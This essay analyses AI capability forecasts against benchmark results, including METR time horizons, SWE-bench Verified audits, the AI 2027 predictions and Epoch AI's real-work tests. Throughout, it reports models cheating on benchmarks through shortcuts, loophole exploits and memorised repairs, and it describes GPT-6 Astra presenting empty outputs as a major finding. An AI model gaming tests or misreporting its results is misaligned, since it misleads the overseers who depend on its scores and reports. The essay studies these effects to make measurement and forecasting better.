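| Claude Opus 4.6: all tasks or private tasks only | 0.7 | 2.7 | 1.5 to 3.6 |
| GPT-5.4: cheating as success or failure | 1.2 | 4.3 | 2.5 to 5.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol: cheating dropped or failed | 2.7 | 9.5 | 5.6 to 13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol: cheating as success or failure | At least 4.6 | 16.5 | 9.6 to 22 |

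The last row needs the most caution because METR (2026) says 270 hours is well beyond the range its suite can measure reliably. Only 1.4 of the 4.6 doublings lie below 30 hours, the length of the longest task. So the 16 months measures how much the published figure depends on the scoring rule, rather than a range of dates for Sol's true ability.

Any error in the doubling time also affects the conversion. If shortcuts have made the trend look too steep, each doubling takes longer than 3.6 months, and the disputes correspond to more calendar time than the table shows. At the long-run rate of one doubling every 196 days, Sol's gap would be about two and a half years.

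### A forecast defined by a score

Forecasters often define a prediction by a benchmark score because anyone can check it later. The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August 2025, as Aaron Staley noted in a LessWrong thread, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). The best score was then about 75%, up from about 64% when the scenario came out, so it had risen about half as much as predicted.

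The prediction failed on the terms the forecasters chose. The failure is much less clear as evidence about AI ability, because OpenAI's later audit found serious faults in about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. A score of 85% requires 425 passes, but only 418 tasks remain without those 82. If no honest solution could pass a faulty task, the prediction could have come true only if at least seven passes reflected something other than skill at repairing code.

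A score of 75% is 375 passes. If all of them were on the 418 sound tasks, the best model solved 90% of those tasks, more than *AI 2027* predicted. But a model may also pass faulty tasks, and GPT-5.2 later passed 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible. If 31 of the 375 passes were on such tasks, the rate on sound tasks would be 82%. If 7.6% of the remaining passes were also incomplete repairs, the share that Yao and colleagues found with a later model, the rate would fall to 76%. Correcting for memorised repairs would lower it further by an unknown amount. The forecast was therefore too low, slightly too high or much too high, depending on which faults are corrected for.

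The forecast still counts as a miss even though the benchmark has been discredited, because it predicted a score and the actual score was lower. If forecasters could reinterpret a question after an audit, every track record would be worthless. But the miss should count as only weak evidence about the scenario's larger claims.

By the same arithmetic, the median forecast of 88% in Epoch AI's survey means 440 passes, 22 more than the number of tasks left after the faulty ones are removed. Any forecast close to 100% implies that nearly all the tasks work.

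Another part of *AI 2027* depended on time horizons. A second commenter in the thread pointed out that the scenario's faster-than-exponential curve put the 80%-success horizon at four hours by the end of 2025. GPT-5's was 25 minutes in August. METR counts the cheating it detects as failure, which could have lowered the measured figure somewhat, but the gap is still more than threefold after allowing for an effect of 1.2 doublings, as seen with GPT-5.4. By November 2026 the comparison had reversed on a different measure, with Mowshowitz judging that the acceleration METR reported at Anthropic was several months ahead of the scenario's timeline.

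### Where forecasters were too cautious and too bold

Epoch AI's survey is the best available record of a large group's forecasts. Its median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high, which shortcuts can't explain because they would have raised the actual scores. They also can't explain why revenue was higher than expected, since it came from customers paying for the models.

Individual forecasters have also erred in both directions on time horizons. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) reports that its author had seen fairly strong arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. Progress had still sped up, with the horizon doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and about 210 over the longer run. Opus 4.6 passed eight hours in February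 2026, so the very fast scenario was about half a year early.

The opposite surprise came soon afterwards, when progress outpaced a forecast by Ajeya Cotra. On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted the longest time horizon METR would measure by the end of the year. The best model then had a horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours by year-end. Cotra chose a median of 24 hours to allow for faster recent progress, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. In March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) abandoned the forecast and guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours by December, if anyone could measure it.

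Most of the surprise depended on a handful of public tasks. The time horizon rose from five hours for Opus 4.5 to 12 for Opus 4.6 in two and a half months. That is 1.3 doublings, when the long-run trend would have given 0.4. On the private tasks alone, Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 7.2 hours. Opus 4.5's horizon probably changed by no more than a tenth without the public tasks, so the gain between the two models would be about 0.5 doublings, close to the trend. Detected cheating by Opus 4.6 can't have produced the surprise, because METR's standard rule already counted it as failure.

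That doesn't mean shortcuts produced it, since a talent for optimisation would explain the same pattern. Cotra's other evidence was that Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and that agents had built a web browser and a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months. Those projects had very precise specifications, which makes them easier than most work of that length. But a passable compiler is hard to produce by exploiting a loophole, so the projects are good evidence that forecasters had underestimated real ability and not only scores.

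Which of Cotra's two forecasts did better depends on how METR scores cheating. If the working week reported for GPT-6 Astra means about 40 hours, the outcome is at the top of the range Cotra forecast in January and far below the 100 hours in the other forecast. If METR had counted cheating as success, Sol would already have been above 100 hours in June. METR also changed its tasks in November, so the latest figures come from a different suite than the one Cotra had in mind in January.

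### Trends in real work

Forecasters can check whether benchmark trends reflect ability by comparing them with work that has no answer key to find and no automatic grader to exploit. Epoch AI has tested models on tasks its own staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and marked the results by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the items in the marking scheme, but someone would still have had to reject or revise every piece of work. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that six models all fell short of the employee standard, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch AI's own capability index.

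In one of the failures, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a major finding about the models. An automatic grader that checked only for a completed experiment and a report would probably have passed this work.

These results show a large gap in level but provide little evidence about slope. A strict count of finished tasks would stay at zero while the quality of the work rose from 20% to 90% of the standard, then jump once the work met it. Epoch AI also removed a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch's staff have now partly automated that step. Dropping tasks once models can do them keeps a test difficult, but the average score on the remaining tasks then understates progress, so b(t) falls for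 a reason unrelated to cheating.

OpenAI has published figures that bear on slope more directly. Its *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks that staff gave them and that would take a person two to four hours. In March the figure was 23%. METR's curve offers a rough way to compare this with a time horizon. With β = 1, the odds of success on a task of fixed length rise in proportion to the horizon. The odds went from 0.30 to 0.85, which is 2.9 times as high, or 1.5 doublings in seven months:

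7/1.5 = 4.6 months per doubling

That is slower than METR's 3.6 months but inside its interval. The estimate depends heavily on the assumed steepness of the curve, since β = 0.5 would give 2.3 months and β = 1.5 would give 6.9. The figures also understate progress if the staff delegated harder tasks as the agents improved, and overstate it if the staff learned which tasks to keep for themselves.

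On the same curve, success on 46% of tasks of about three hours implies a time horizon of roughly two and a half hours. The reported horizon for GPT-6 Astra on METR's tasks is about a working week, some four doublings longer. A forecaster could therefore estimate the pace of progress about right and still be more than a year off on when agents will do such work reliably inside a company.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses data published by OpenAI and Google to find the length of task at which agents succeed 80% of the time inside each company (their internal horizon). Naam compares this with an estimate for the same models on METR's scale, derived from their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. When the internal horizons are compared with the best models of 1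 September instead, the ratios are 133 and 177, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than either the METR trend or *AI 2027* would predict, so the error would be in the growth rate as well as the level.

This is the strongest published evidence that the benchmark trend exaggerates progress in practice, but the METR side of the comparison is mostly converted from another index, so conversion errors affect the ratios. An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to tasks that agents fail for reasons unrelated to length. Suppose 15% of the tasks that staff assign are impossible because the agent lacks access to something or the request makes no sense. An agent must then succeed on 94% of the possible tasks to reach 80% overall, which, with β = 1, reduces its 80% horizon to about a quarter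 of what it would otherwise be. Naam's critics have raised the problem of impossible tasks. OpenAI's figures suggest that the kind of task also matters a great deal, since its agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models.

Even if the objection is right, an agent is less useful where some tasks are impossible than in a benchmark where every task is possible, so the benchmark figure is still a poor guide to work inside companies. The objection does weaken the inference that ability is growing slowly, because a fixed share of impossible tasks lowers the 80% horizon much more than the 50% horizon, and the growth from 23% to 46% was fast.

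METR's own judgement tasks give a third, vaguer comparison. METR's researchers considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reach "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". These two verbal grades show progress, but they aren't enough to calculate a doubling time. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish.

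Epoch AI has found a similar divide among benchmarks. It detected an acceleration on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer and developers can train models on the result. It found no comparable acceleration on WeirdML V2, which gave models no external tools. Shortcuts would explain this pattern, since an agent without tools has fewer of them. Epoch AI prefers another explanation, that developers have not concentrated their training on work without tools. It also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change of pace with confidence.

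### Critics and defenders of the METR trend

Witkin's *Against the METR graph* disputes a common defence of METR's trend, that its errors affect every model alike and so change the level but not the slope. To get its human times, METR timed about three people per task, mostly recruited through its staff's professional contacts and paid partly by the hour, which gave them less reason to hurry. When METR compared such people with its own engineers on problems from its code, the engineers were 5 to 18 times faster.

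If the human times were too long by the same factor for every task, correcting them would lower the estimates without changing the doubling time. Witkin argues that the factor probably varies, because very short tasks take even an expert a few seconds, while a long task may take far less time for someone who knows the field. Correcting the human times would then compress the range of task lengths and lengthen the doubling time. Contamination may be uneven too. Of the 35 families of tasks that Witkin could identify in HCAST, which supplies most of METR's longer tasks, 11 had public solutions and another 10 were public without solutions. METR's published intervals for the early results did not include uncertainty about the human times.

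The best reply is that the tasks vary so much in length that even an error that grows with task length makes little difference to the slope of the trend. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025), who introduced the time horizon, timed people on tasks from two existing collections and on 66 new short ones. One of the researchers explains in a post for METR that the tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000 in length, or about 13 doublings. The slope would hardly change, for example, if GPT-2's horizon were three seconds rather than half a second.

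Witkin's own figures can be used to test this reply. In the worst case, the human times are 5 times too long for the shortest tasks and 18 times too long for the longest. The difference is a factor of 3.6, or 1.8 doublings. Over six years with a doubling every seven months, it would reduce the total from 10.3 doublings to about 8.4 and lengthen the doubling time to 8.5 months, but models would still be improving exponentially. If the whole error fell within a single year in which the horizon seemed to double every 3.6 months, the true doubling time would be about eight months.

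The long-run trend is therefore much more robust than any recent acceleration. Re-analyses have found the long-run trend stable. ErnestScribbler allowed for failed human attempts, few attempts per task and guessed times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. When METR (2026) replaced part of its suite in January, the long-run doubling time stayed at 196 days. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger people. If METR did, the longest tasks would look shorter than they are, and the true slope would be steeper than measured, which is the opposite of Witkin's concern.

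METR's researcher concedes that most of the longer tasks have no measured human times, so a consistent error in estimating them could have distorted the apparent acceleration in 2025. Nguyen and Fithian point out that 30-minute tasks are hardly harder for models than two-minute tasks. If models improved steadily, the horizon would therefore rise quickly through that range and then appear to slow down, even though the pace of AI progress had not changed.

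But the trend with stronger evidence has predicted later progress less accurately. In the same METR post, from the end of 2025, the researcher stands by an extrapolation that puts the time horizon at 167 working hours in 2030. Starting from a horizon of one working week in November 2026 and doubling every 3.6 months, models would reach 167 hours by the middle of 2027. A forecaster who discounted the acceleration because the evidence for it was weak would have underestimated the pace of progress, as Cotra did in January.

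The most useful point in the graph's defense comes from a reader of Witkin's essay, who argues that the graph clearly contains some information, so critics should say what they expect to happen instead. Some critics had predicted that the exponential trend would be confined to software. METR then applied its method to other fields and found that, compared with software, horizons were fairly similar in mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a computer screen. At November's pace, those tasks are 19 to 24 months behind software, if the skills they require are improving equally fast.

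Small changes in the slope matter most in forecasts that assume acceleration. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has a model in which each doubling of the horizon may take less time than the one before. METR's researcher notes that the number controlling this effect can move the arrival of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050, and that there is little data to estimate it from. A bias that grows faster each year would look exactly like this acceleration. Years of smooth data on the horizon's level would not rule out such a bias, but a few reruns with shortcuts blocked, on models released a year apart, would help.

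### Practices for forecasters

A forecast about a score should specify how the score is measured. For a time horizon, that means the version of the task suite, the success rate and the treatment of cheating. For a coding benchmark, it means the scaffold, the network access and the number of attempts. The forecast should also specify how it will be resolved if the benchmark's owner repairs or withdraws the benchmark. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, so anyone with an open question about its later scores needed such a provision.

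Forecasting the pass rate and the solve rate separately makes errors easier to diagnose. For example, a forecaster might expect a model to pass 85% of the tasks on SWE-Bench Pro and to solve 60% without a shortcut, which implies that 29% of the passes use shortcuts. In Cursor's audit, Claude Opus 4.8 Max had a pass rate of 87% and a solve rate of about 32%. The forecaster would have been nearly right about the pass rate but would have badly underestimated how many of the passes used shortcuts. A forecast of the pass rate alone would not have revealed that error. It also helps to forecast the closed-environment rate, which was 73% and comes closer to what the model could do.

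Before predicting a very high score, a forecaster should estimate the highest score a model could get without shortcuts. If 10% of the tasks probably reject correct solutions, a forecast of 95% implies that the model will pass some of those tasks through memorisation or lucky guesses.

Intervals should also allow for the risk that an audit will change the result. Suppose a forecaster expects a horizon of 40 hours and is 80% confident that it will be between 20 and 80, which is one doubling either way. In a normal distribution, that corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.78 doublings. If disputes over scoring add an independent uncertainty with a standard deviation of 1.2 doublings, the combined figure is

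√(0.78² + 1.2²) = 1.43 doublings

and the 80% interval becomes 11 to 142 hours. That is uncomfortably wide, but Sol's published estimates covered an even wider range. A forecaster who knows which rule METR will apply can leave out most of the extra uncertainty when predicting the published number. It belongs in any forecast of what the model can do.

For a yes-or-no question, the forecaster can treat an audit as a separate possibility. If a model has a 70% chance of passing a mark under the present rules and a 40% chance under stricter ones, and there is a 20% chance that the stricter rules will apply, the forecast should be

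0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.64

A forecaster who records the three inputs along with the answer can later check whether any mistake was about the models or the test.
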